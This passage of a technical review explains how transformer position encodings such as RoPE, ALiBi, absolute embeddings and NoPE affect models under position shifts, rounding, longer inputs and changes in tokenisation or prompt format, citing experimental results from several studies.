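| Direct shift | All of them rise by k | 0.13–0.52 | At most 0.0003 |
| Left padding | A server puts k padding tokens in front of a short prompt to match others in the batch, and counts them | 0.13–0.52 | At most 0.0003 |
| Cached prefix | A server stores the keys and values of the prompt up to the final question as computed k positions later | 0.13–0.52 | At most 0.0003 |
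| Sliding window | The KV cache keeps only the first four slots and the 128 most recent, with numbers shifted by k | 0.04–0.50 | At most 0.0003 |

An accuracy change of 0.0003 is one question in 3,000. Across all four situations, the 21 models with RoPE or ALiBi changed 40 of 948,000 answers. The models with absolute embeddings changed 70–100% of their answers under the direct shift of 256. No model's accuracy fell by more than 0.52, so some of the changed answers must have been wrong before the shift.

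Numbering only the real tokens is a simple fix for the problem with left padding. Sinha and colleagues published sample code that does this by deriving the position numbers from the attention mask, the list that marks which tokens are real.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their assumption that one disrupted step ruins a whole search. They used two of the models they had trained from scratch on Countdown, one with 12 layers and RoPE and the other with 48 layers and absolute embeddings. As the models read existing traces, they examined the predictions that determine where the search goes next. Shifting positions by 16 or 64 changed none of the RoPE model's 94,278 such predictions. In the model with absolute embeddings, the same shifts changed 25.7% and 28.3% of these predictions, respectively.

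The models then generated their own searches, and the researchers shifted all the position numbers partway through. The shift did not change the RoPE model's outcome on any of the 2,128 problems. The model with absolute embeddings solved 52.7% of its 1,143 problems without a shift, but its success rate fell by 40 percentage points at a shift of 16 and by 39 at a shift of 64. The assumption holds often but not always, since this model still solved about one problem in eight after a shift. The two models differ in depth and training data, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than the results within each model.

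These experiments show that predictions depend on absolute position numbers in models with a position table, but not how such a model would treat the same sentence at position 256 of an ordinary document, where other text comes before it. Some of the damage may come from starting at a shifted position with no text before it, which is unfamiliar to the model. A model could learn to handle this. Sinha and colleagues cite a translation model that Kiyono and colleagues trained with shifted position numbers in 2021, which did better on lengths both inside and outside its training range.

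### Where rounding breaks the invariance

The cancellation in RoPE is exact only if the arithmetic is exact. Developers often train and run large models in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit number format. It keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 0.5 and 1 it can represent only multiples of 1/256, or about 0.004.

The rotary pair from earlier has an exact dot product of 0.9553 both at positions 10 and 7 and at positions 110 and 107. If software rotates the query and key precisely and then rounds each number to bfloat16, the dot product is 0.9540 at the first two positions and 0.9557 at the second two. The rounding errors depend on the rotation angles, which depend on the absolute positions, so the score also depends on the absolute positions.

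In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined a setup with this same order of operations. The software applies the rotation in 32-bit precision, but the fast attention routine that computes the dot products requires bfloat16. They ran LLaMA-2-7B on 50 texts of 4,096 tokens and compared its attention weights under a shift of 16 with those under other shifts between 0 and 2,000. The attention weights differed in bfloat16, but the difference disappeared when they used 32-bit numbers throughout. The difference was much smaller in a randomly initialized model, even in bfloat16, so pretraining must amplify the errors.

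Most of the difference came from attention to the first token of the text. Without that token, attention among the remaining tokens still depended only on their relative positions. The first token in a trained model is often an attention sink, which draws a large share of attention whatever its content, and this may be why small errors there add up. The difference in the first token's scores also grew with the length of the text, which Wang and colleagues varied from 64 to 8,192 tokens. They hypothesize that the first token's position number works as an absolute position under bfloat16.

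To test whether rounding errors in RoPE affect performance, Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B further on long windows that each contained several documents, with attention between documents blocked. One version numbered the tokens continuously through the window, and the other restarted the numbers at each document. Within a document, the two schemes differ only by a constant shift in position numbers, so exact RoPE should give identical results. Restarting the numbers raised the score on RULER, a benchmark for long texts, from 64.31 to 65.75 at 128,000 tokens and from 70.87 to 73.34 at 64,000. In a second comparison, with training windows of 64,000 tokens, the score barely changed at full length (69.97 against 70.03) and fell slightly at 32,000 tokens. The scores are averages over five checkpoints near the end of each run, but the runs were not repeated with different random seeds,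 so the gain may be partly noise.

The bfloat16 results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that position shifts usually change the attention weights of RoPE models without changing their answers. When they repeated the direct shift in bfloat16, the RoPE models stayed within 0.022 of their unshifted accuracy. They left out the smallest Pythia model, which could hardly do the tasks in bfloat16 even without a shift. The change in accuracy was statistically significant only for two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, at shifts of 64 or more. However, the prompts in these tests had at most about 3,000 tokens, and the errors that Wang and colleagues measured grow with length.

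ALiBi did much worse. The BLOOM models lost 0.007–0.033 in accuracy at a shift of 256 and 0.28–0.36 at a shift of 1,024. The cause is probably how the BLOOM code implements ALiBi. It adds a slope times the key's absolute position to each attention score, instead of subtracting the slope times the distance between query and key. For a given query, the two versions differ by the same constant at every key, and the softmax removes that constant.

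In bfloat16, the second version loses information at high positions. In a head with a slope of 1/2, neighbouring tokens at positions 6 and 7 get the values 3 and 3.5, which bfloat16 represents exactly. After a shift of 1,024, the values should be 515 and 515.5, but between 512 and 1,024 bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 4. Both values round to 516, so this term no longer shows which token is closer. Whether an encoding is invariant in practice therefore depends on the code and the number format as well as the formula.

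### Small shifts and stretched spacing

A model's software can also accept position numbers that are not integers. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, used this to treat a text as a signal in continuous time, in which each token has a duration d. An ordinary token lasts one unit. A token's position is the sum of the durations before it, and its duration also scales the attention it receives:

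a_ij = d_j exp(s_ij) / Σ_(r ≤ i) d_r exp(s_ir)

The first experiment shifted whole sentences by up to 10 positions, using "The capital of France is", "The Great Gatsby is my favourite" and "O Romeo, Romeo, wherefore art thou". The shift had a negligible effect on the predictions of Llama 3 and five other recent models, including Mistral and Gemma.

GPT-2, which has a learned position table, was less stable. Moderate shifts changed its probabilities but not its most likely token, since a token can lose some of its lead and still be the most likely. This is compatible with the high change rates that Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-2, because the shifts here were smaller and three short prompts give little information about an average over thousands of positions.

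The France prompt also appears in the code that Sinha and colleagues published, but with a different outcome. There, the medium-sized GPT-2 predicts " Paris" normally and " the" after a shift of 10. This change can't be attributed to the shift alone, because the code also puts two special tokens in front of the shifted prompt and none in front of the original, and it leaves the first of them at position 0. The shifted run therefore also differs in its text, its length and the spacing of its position numbers, and any of these could have changed the prediction.

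Marro and colleagues then stretched or compressed the sentences by changing all the durations, and the predictions changed visibly in every model. Under their formula, a duration common to all tokens cancels out of the attention weights, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, but it still changes the spacing between tokens. If every token lasts two units, " is" stands two positions after " France" instead of one. If the start token, in models that have one, was stretched along with the rest, these changed distances must explain the changed predictions. Models with RoPE are thus sensitive to the distances between tokens but not to where the text starts.

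### Why an index shift cannot settle what an insertion does

Zhang and colleagues tested distance more directly in a control experiment on the same 33 models. They kept the position numbers of the first P tokens of each prompt and started the rest at P + k, leaving a gap in the numbering. The text and the number of positions at which the model computes stay the same, but the distance between any two tokens on opposite sides of the gap grows by k.

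Answers changed under all three encodings, and accuracy shifted by up to 0.44 with a gap of only 64. The change was significant in 63 of 64 combinations of RoPE model and gap size, and in 19 of 20 for ALiBi. Under RoPE, a gap changes answers because the score between two tokens depends on their distance. In the rotary pair used above, a gap of 16 between the two tokens raises their distance from 3 to 19, which changes the score from cos(0.3) = 0.955 to cos(1.9) = −0.323.

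Inserting dots between a question and its answer slot increases the distance between them, which could change the answer even in a RoPE model whose predictions stay the same under an index shift. The shift also can't be used to test the other effects of an insertion, since it adds no dots.

Inserting dots before the whole prompt is closer to shifting its position numbers, but the two are still hard to compare in a model with absolute embeddings. A shift leaves the early positions empty, so the model has fewer tokens to attend to than the position numbers imply, whereas inserted dots fill those positions. A shift could therefore do more harm than inserted text that moves the prompt just as far. Subtracting the shift's effect from the insertion's effect would then give a misleading estimate of what the inserted tokens do.

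The gap experiment has a similar weakness. Ordinary training text has no gaps in its numbering, so a model always has tokens close to the position it is computing. Suppose a gap of 64 lowers a RoPE model's accuracy by 0.10, while 64 dots in the same place lower it by only 0.02. The dots may have helped the model compute the answer, offsetting most of the harm from the longer distance. Or the longer distance may do little harm, and the empty stretch may have caused most of the 0.10 drop.

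## Moving the answer to distances and lengths not seen in training

A model with rotary embeddings (RoPE) passes every index-shift test even with random weights, because the formula for the attention score makes its predictions the same wherever the text starts. Without training, however, those predictions are useless. Positional generalisation also requires correct answers, so the model has to learn rules that still work when distances or lengths change.

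Inserting 1,000 tokens of unrelated text between "What is the capital of France?" and "Answer:" moves the final colon 1,000 tokens further from " France" and divides the colon's attention among 1,000 more tokens. Either change can cause errors, even in a prompt no longer than the training texts. The prompt may also be longer than any text in the training data. A model's ability to handle such prompts is called *length generalisation*, and researchers measure it by training on short texts and testing on longer ones.

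### A rotary angle outside the trained range

At a distance of D positions, a rotary pair contributes |q| |k| cos(θD + φ) to the attention score, where θ is the pair's rotation per position. With a base of 10,000 and 128-dimensional queries, the slowest pair rotates only 0.000115 radians per position.

If a model is trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the largest distance in training is 2,047. At that distance, the slowest pair has turned by 0.24 radians, or about 14 degrees. If φ is 0, the cosine stays between 0.97 and 1 throughout training, so the pair acts almost as a constant. At a distance of 8,000, the angle is 0.92 radians and the cosine is 0.60, which is far outside the range the head was trained on.

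The fastest pair doesn't have this problem because it turns by one radian per position. It made more than 300 full turns within the training length and passed through practically every angle.

New angles are only part of the difficulty, however. *Distance generalization in transformers* describes an experiment in which every text had 256 tokens, in both training and testing. The model had to copy ten random tokens after a delay, which was always between 15 and 25 positions during training. The attention heads still compared tokens at all distances up to 255, so RoPE produced no new angles at test time. Even so, the RoPE model did worst on delays not seen in training. ALiBi did better, and a model with no position encoding (NoPE) did best. The RoPE model's training had included the longer distances but had never required it to retrieve a token across them.

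Training on delays of up to 50 positions instead of 5 improved accuracy on unseen delays, but the gain was less than proportional to the increase in range. The advantage of using no positional encoding (NoPE) also depended on model size. Small NoPE models struggled to learn the copying task even at the trained delays.

### Three influential studies from 2023 and 2024

Three earlier studies shaped how researchers think about length generalisation. They used small models and artificial tasks, and later work has revised some of their conclusions.

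Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared five options for encoding position: sinusoidal absolute positions, RoPE, ALiBi, the relative bias of Google's T5 model, and no encoding. They trained models of about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition, with three random seeds for each combination of encoding and task. For the tasks they generated themselves, training examples had lengths up to 20 and test examples up to 40.

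Nearly all the models were close to perfect at the trained lengths. At longer lengths, NoPE had the best average rank, followed by T5's bias, then ALiBi, with RoPE and absolute positions at the bottom. T5's bias has an advantage here because it looks up a learned number for each distance and uses the same number for all distances above a threshold. RoPE is invariant to an index shift and sinusoidal positions are not, yet the two behaved much alike at new lengths, so this invariance guarantees little about performance there. Average ranks don't show how large the differences between methods are.

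Kazemnejad and colleagues also proved that a model without an encoding can reconstruct absolute positions in its first layer. Later layers can then produce attention scores of the form

q_n · k_m = f_content(q, k) + f_relative(n − m)

so the model can build a relative encoding for itself. Whether training finds this solution is a separate matter. When the researchers compared attention patterns, those of the NoPE models most resembled the patterns of models with T5's bias.

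Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, blamed position values that the model had never met, for relative encodings as well as absolute ones. Their remedy was to train on short texts with position numbers from a much larger range:

1. Choose a maximum position L far above the longest test length. They used 2,048.
2. At each training step, draw a text length n between 1 and the training maximum, here 40.
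3. Draw n different numbers from 1 to L, with every set of n numbers equally likely.
4. Sort the numbers and give them to the tokens in that order. All texts in the batch share the same numbers.
5. At test time, draw numbers for the longer text in the same way.

A five-token text might get the positions 212, 640, 903, 1,377 and 1,940. Neighbouring tokens are on average about 50 positions apart in a 40-token text but only about 4 apart in a 500-token text, so a head can't use a fixed offset to find the previous token and has to learn from the order of the numbers.

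The researchers trained 6,000 models on 15 tasks and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over those lengths, for five tasks where random guessing would score 50%. "Relative" is the positional encoding used in Transformer-XL.

| Task | Relative | Relative, randomised | RoPE | RoPE, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the token missing from a repeated string | 54.0 | 100.0 | 56.5 | 88.7 |
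| Reverse a string | 58.3 | 95.1 | 51.9 | 69.9 |
| Duplicate a string | 51.7 | 75.1 | 50.9 | 68.9 |
| Add binary numbers | 54.3 | 64.5 | 50.4 | 60.2 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 52.2 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 51.7 |

On average across the 15 tasks, the best randomised encoding beat the best ordinary one by 12.0 percentage points. But randomising positions hardly helped with multiplication, so unfamiliar position values can't be the only obstacle. These figures are the best of ten seeds and three learning rates, so they show what training can achieve, not its typical result. The models were encoders, which attend in both directions, so their poor results without a position encoding don't contradict the success of NoPE in causal models.

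How much the choice of seed matters became clear in the third study, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. Their models had 25 million parameters and learned to add numbers of up to 40 digits. The best one then added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy. The recipe had four parts:

- The model wrote and read numbers with the last digit first, so each step needed only two digits and a carry.
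- Letters marked matching digits, as in "a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1" for 42 + 39 = 81.
- The position numbers were random, as in the method of Ruoss and colleagues.
- The encoding was FIRE, which divides a function of the distance by the same function of the query's position. The result stays between 0 and 1 however long the text becomes.

How well each part worked depended on the others. Random positions helped FIRE a great deal but harmed KerpleLog, another relative encoding. None of the encodings generalised without the letters.

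The success also depended on random choices in training. Ten FIRE models were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All ten had almost no training loss and perfect accuracy at the trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing the order of the training data had a similar effect, although some initial weights gave good results with every order.

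### Which of these findings have held up

Studies have repeatedly confirmed that chance affects the results. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) reports 98% accuracy on 100-digit addition when the model writes out intermediate steps and uses Hard-ALiBi, a variant of ALiBi. Its results still varied significantly between random seeds, though less than those of Zhou and colleagues.

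In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) combined three model sizes with nine choices of position encoding and trained each of the 27 configurations with five seeds. The models were trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested on inputs of up to 256. On a task that requires tracking brackets nested to any depth, only one seed of one configuration, which had no position encoding, succeeded at every length.

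NoPE has not consistently ranked first in other studies. Zhou and colleagues found that FIRE worked better than NoPE for addition. Altabaa and colleagues found that no encoding was best on every task. Sinusoidal positions generalised when the model had to look up an item by its position in a list, while relative encodings generalised when it had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) found that ALiBi was the most robust encoding on a set of algorithmic tasks, with FIRE close behind, and that NoPE was competitive on only one task.

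Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers trained the models with absolute positional encodings. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained them only on the first positions, so the later ones were new at test time. If training covers every position, as standard language-model training does, absolute encodings can outperform no positional encoding (NoPE). In that paper's experiments, NoPE models did poorly on tasks such as finding and continuing an earlier pattern.

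NoPE also has limits in larger language models. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) compares a 1.1-billion-parameter model without position encoding to TinyLlama, which uses RoPE. The two models performed similarly up to the training length of 2,048 tokens. Beyond that length, both got worse, but TinyLlama declined more.

RoPE does poorly beyond the training length in most of these comparisons, but Singh and colleagues found that it did well on a simple task. They trained a two-layer transformer on texts of at most 16 tokens to output the token three places back. At 48 tokens, accuracy was still perfect with RoPE but had fallen to 0.37 with learned absolute positions.

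*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. For a single attention head, a relative encoding generalises to new lengths if and only if the offset the head needs settles on one value at nearly all positions and the encoding can give that offset the highest score. Attending to the token three places back meets the first condition. Copying a whole string doesn't, because the offset from each copied token to its original grows with the string's length. A head can still solve some tasks with changing offsets by matching content instead of position.

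Dots between a question and its answer slot are a case of the second kind. The number of dots changes the offset from the colon to " France", so a head that learned a fixed offset will miss the word, but a head that attends to country names can still find it.

In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) replace the random integers used in earlier randomised position methods with random continuous values. They report better results on both unseen lengths and commonsense benchmarks.

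### Search problems with large position shifts

Written searches for solutions to the number game Countdown provide a test that falls between copying and ordinary language. They consist of similar fragments, such as trying a sum, rejecting it and going back, and each fragment can begin early or late in the text. Zhang and colleagues trained 54 models on such searches, one for every combination of three sizes, three shapes (deep, balanced or wide), two encodings and three training sets. One set contained breadth-first searches, which explore many options at the same level before going further. Another contained depth-first searches, which follow one option down and then backtrack. The third mixed the two equally, so similar fragments appeared at widely different positions.

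The comparison used 27 pairs of models that differed only in position encoding. Averaged over the three test sets, RoPE beat absolute embeddings in 25 pairs. Its mean advantage was 0.6 percentage points for small models, 1.2 for medium and 3.3 for large.

The widest gap that the researchers highlight is between large wide models trained on the mixture, which have 12 layers and vectors of 1,536 numbers. On mixed problems, the model with absolute embeddings had an accuracy of 0.4215 and the one with RoPE 0.5425. With 2,000 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about 0.011, so the choice of problems can't explain the difference. Variation between training runs might explain some of it, because each configuration was trained only once. The two encodings also came from different code bases, GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX.

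Absolute embeddings did not cause the same collapse in narrower models, so the low score depends on the width as well as the encoding. A model with the same 12 layers and half the width reached 0.5360, nearly as much as the large RoPE model. A 48-layer model with about as many parameters in its layers as the large wide one reached 0.5330.

The theory that goes with these experiments bounds how much a model's failure rate can change between two kinds of search:

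|R_new − R_old| ≤ K W + 2ε

R is the failure rate. W measures how different the two kinds are in twelve statistics, such as tree depth and the rate of backtracking. K is the largest change in the failure rate per unit of that difference, and ε is the error from describing a search by those statistics alone. Zhang and colleagues prove this inequality assuming that ε is small and that K exists.

They prove that absolute embeddings change the attention scores in a moved fragment, but they only assume that one such change can ruin the whole search, so they do not prove that absolute embeddings make K large. The small K they derive for RoPE also depends on an assumption, that the task itself changes smoothly with the twelve statistics. Some evidence supports using these statistics. On two of the trained models, a classifier given only those twelve numbers predicted well which problems the model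 would solve.

RoPE's invariance also applies only to scores within a fragment, not to scores between the fragment and the original problem when inserted text separates them. Because the models were trained and tested on the same mixture, the 12-point gap shows how well they learned from fragments at varying positions, not how accurate they are at new lengths.

### Where the relevant passage stands in a long prompt

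In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that language models answered questions about a set of documents best when the relevant document came first or last. Accuracy was lowest when that document was in the middle, a pattern they called *lost in the middle*. This kind of test is useful for checking the effect of distance because the prompt length can stay the same, although moving a document also changes which texts surround it.

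In current models the effect has become small for this kind of question, at least in English. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed the relevant document at five points among 20 documents and asked 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst placements was 6.8 percentage points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 2.1 and 3.5 for all the others, including DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. A gap of 2 points is only ten answers out of 500, and the best and worst of five scores rarely match exactly even when placement has no effect. In Arabic, the gap was 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 but 1.2 for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues also conclude that position has almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

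Accuracy drops much more when the question itself moves. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Countdown researchers) placed a school mathematics problem in a long prompt of other material. The problem was either at the end, right before the model's response, or in the middle, with about half of the material after it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moves from the end to the middle and the other material consists of similar problems with worked solutions.

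| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −86 | −84 | −94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | 0 | −6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 |

When the problems were at the end of the prompt, every model solved at least 86% of them at every length, so the total amount of text was not the main obstacle. Each cell compares two sets of only 50 answers. After correction for multiple comparisons, only six drops are statistically significant: all three for Qwen, and the drops at 64,000 tokens for the two MiMo models and GLM-4.7-FlashX.

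The kind of text between the problem and the answer mattered as much as its length. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues removed the worked solutions from this text and left only unanswered questions, all four newer models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1) lost 16 to 56 points. At 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 100% to 68%.

The preference for certain positions may be a reasonable response to the training data. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) argues that a model trained to predict answers learns how likely each document is to contain the answer. If useful documents tend to appear in certain positions, the model will use position as evidence. To remove this evidence, the researchers trained models further with the relevant document in a random slot among 20 and the others shuffled. The training target was the answer the same model gives when it reads only the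 relevant document. This flattened the curve in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

### What a failure at a later answer slot shows

Researchers need to check that a model learned the task before they attribute its errors to position. Altabaa and colleagues included parity, which asks whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. Even with strings of length 8 and the largest training set, their models got only 49.7–59.1% of the training examples right, so poor results on longer strings would not show whether the models had trouble with position.

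If a model does well at familiar lengths, its errors at longer ones can show which part of the solution failed. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to add numbers of up to ten digits failed at eleven, often because they added digits adjacent to the correct ones. The models could still add, but they misaligned the numbers. In the 100-digit sums, errors were about as frequent with a carry as without one. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, which an exact-match score counts as a complete failure.

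Language models can make the same kind of mistake with whole questions, solving a nearby problem instead of the one they were asked. In the first five models that Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it came at the end.

Adding a second copy of the problem at the end of the prompt helps show whether a model has lost the ability to solve it or has failed to find it. At 8,000 tokens, the added copy brought all nine models within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. Repeating the problem in the middle instead left Qwen at 4% and raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro only from 68% to 72%, so repetition alone doesn't explain the recovery. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end fully restored accuracy in two of the four models tested, while Qwen and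 GLM-4.7-FlashX remained 10 and 12 points short. For those two, the other copy far back in the text may have lowered accuracy, or the longer prompt may have made the task harder in some other way.

If a model fails at a new distance or length, its procedure as a whole doesn't carry over, but the same architecture may still be able to learn one that does. The ten addition models of Zhou and colleagues were indistinguishable at the trained lengths, but their results on longer sums showed that some had learned a more general procedure than others.

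## Changing whitespace, punctuation marks and prompt format

An extra space can change which tokens the model receives, and even which token represents the correct answer. It moves the position where the model predicts the answer by only one token, so the added distance is unlikely to explain the space's effect.

### How one space changes the tokens

GPT-2's tokeniser first cuts a text into chunks, most of which consist of a word and the space before it. It then forms tokens within each chunk by *byte-pair encoding* (BPE), which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as standard in today's language models. To build a vocabulary, BPE splits a large collection of text into bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. To encode a new text, it applies the same merges in the same order.

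A given string therefore always produces the same tokens, called its *canonical* tokenisation, although the vocabulary would allow others. For example, " cat" could be one token, a space followed by "cat", or a space followed by "c" and "at".

The table shows GPT-2's tokens for four versions of the France prompt, with a raised dot for each space.

| Edit | Tokens | Token that starts the answer |
|---|---|---|
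| None | The / ·capital / ·of / ·France / ·is | ·Paris |
| Second space before "is" | The / ·capital / ·of / ·France / · / ·is | ·Paris |
| Comma after "France" | The / ·capital / ·of / ·France / , / ·is | ·Paris |
| Space at the end | The / ·capital / ·of / ·France / ·is / · | Paris |

The comma and the doubled space each add one token and leave the other tokens unchanged. The trailing space also adds one token, but it changes the correct next token from " Paris" to "Paris", without the leading space. When several spaces precede a word, GPT-2's tokeniser attaches the last one to the word and keeps the others separate. In training text, the token after a separate space therefore begins with whitespace, so "Paris" almost never follows one.

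The effect is easier to see if we add up the ways of producing the text " Paris". Zheng and colleagues mention a long-standing proposal to calculate the probability of a string as a sum over all its tokenisations:

p(" Paris") = p(·Paris) + p(·) p(Paris | ·) + …

Suppose the model gives ·Paris a probability of 0.8 and the separate space a probability of 0.001. The second term can add at most 0.001 to the total. But once the user has typed the space, the first term no longer applies, and the result depends only on the probability the model assigns to "Paris" after a separate space.

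Whitespace can also change how the neighbouring word is split into tokens. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives an example from program code, where ".factorial" becomes the two tokens ".factor" and "ial". With a space after the dot, the tokens are "." and " factorial", which keeps the word whole. The two versions are the same program, but a model that had to translate it into another programming language did so correctly only with the space. Changing how a name is written can have a similar effect. The Llama 3 tokeniser splits " sortedLst" into " sorted", "L" and "st", but " sorted_lst" into " sorted" and "_lst".

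### The same text in different tokens

Adding a space changes both the text and its tokens. Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of tokenisation by splitting the same text into tokens in unusual ways. They either split the canonical tokens at random into smaller ones from the vocabulary or split all the text into single characters. They tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. The table shows how much of its usual performance each model kept on average.

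| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some losses were much larger than these averages. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, random splits lowered OLMo's accuracy from 77.0% to 39.6%, but Qwen's only from 86.4% to 84.6%. Splitting text into smaller pieces also produces more tokens, so the experiment changes positions and distances along with the segmentation. Performance generally fell as the number of tokens rose.

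A tokenisation that a model has never seen can improve its accuracy on some tasks. Llama 3.1's tokeniser groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as "1", "000" and "000", so that the groups in different numbers line up by place value. Accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting words into characters raised the same model's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%.

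Base models, which have only learned to continue text, did much worse. Zheng and colleagues gave character-level prompts to the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. At best, 32% of the words these models wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. One reply, to a host who had asked for a recipe, began "I aam glade tio hear" and went on about having guests at home. The model had evidently identified the subject of the question but could not write a normal answer.

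Zheng and colleagues explain this by arguing that both kinds of model treat the split words as misspelt. A base model continues the document in the same style, mistakes included, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to respond fluently whatever the instruction looks like. Most of the robustness appeared during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example responses. To find out why, they fine-tuned a small base model several times, changing one feature of the procedure each time, and found that the robustness depended mainly on separating the instruction and response into distinct turns of a conversation.

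This supports the input-distribution explanation, because the base model predicts what usually follows such text. It also means results from base models such as GPT-2 may not apply to the chat models most people use.

### Spaces and names in program code

Program code is useful for testing neutral edits because the rules of the language determine whether two versions mean the same thing. Li, Deng and Nie used 24 rewriting rules for Java and Python. Eighteen added spaces where the language ignores them, and six changed the style of names, as from sortedLst to sorted_lst. They had nine models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters fix bugs, translate programs and summarise programs, then ran tests on the resulting code. For the summaries, they tested code that the model had rebuilt from its own summary.

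The rate for each rule is the share of programs changed by that rule for which the model's output went from correct to incorrect or the reverse. It averaged 8.29% for spacing rules and 9.26% for naming rules. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate of the nine models, had an overall rate of 6.09%, though a single rule could produce a rate of up to 60%. A rule that applies to only a few programs can reach a rate that high by chance.

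Average accuracy hardly reflected these changes. Across the nine models, no rule raised it by more than 0.32 percentage points or lowered it by more than 2.90. If a rule changes every program, flips 8.3% of the outcomes and lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, then 4.3% of the answers have gone from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right.

The models always output the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the flips. But when two tokens are almost equally likely early in a program, an edit can change which one is output, and that can change all the tokens after it. A flip rate of 8% therefore doesn't mean that the models misunderstood 8% of the edited programs.

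Changes in how names split into tokens seem to be part of the cause. Under the spacing rules, 7.37% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's outcomes flipped when at least one name split differently, compared with 5.09% when none did. Under the naming rules, the rates were 10.57% and 6.58%. Longer programs contain more names, so at least one is more likely to split differently, which could explain some of the gap. The flips in programs whose names split the same way must have another cause, such as the additional tokens or the unusual look of the code.

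Li, Deng and Nie also propose that models do worse on spellings that are rare in training data. On GitHub, a large store of public code, they found "()" 144 million times in Java but "( )" only 195,000 times, and adding that space was among the more disruptive edits. But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Adding a space between a dot and a name was also one of the most disruptive edits, even though the result was among the more common variants, with 46 million occurrences in Java against 175 million without the space. This edit turns ".factor" and "ial" into " factorial", so re-segmentation is a more likely cause.

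### Accuracy across prompt formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that formatting choices could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. In a multiple-choice question, these choices include the option labels, a word such as "Answer" and the punctuation between the parts. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning did not remove this sensitivity. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another. If a benchmark uses only one format, its ranking of two models may therefore depend on that format.

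In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested eight newer open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models answered up to 1,000 questions on each of 52 tasks, such as solving logic problems and detecting harassment. Each prompt included two worked examples in the same format as the question. One format might begin with "Question:" and label the options A) and B), while another might begin with "QUESTION-" and put the options on separate lines as 1. and 2.

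Some of these changes are larger than an added space. For example, numbering the answer options instead of lettering them changes the correct answer from "A" to "1", so the model has to predict a different token.

The researchers measured the *spread*, the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across prompt formats. They also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks, and the table shows averages over those ten. For the last column, the model received each question in several formats, and its most common answer counted.

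| Model | Accuracy | Spread | Spread with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.605 | 0.190 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.563 | 0.161 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.741 | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.624 | 0.032 | 0.018 |

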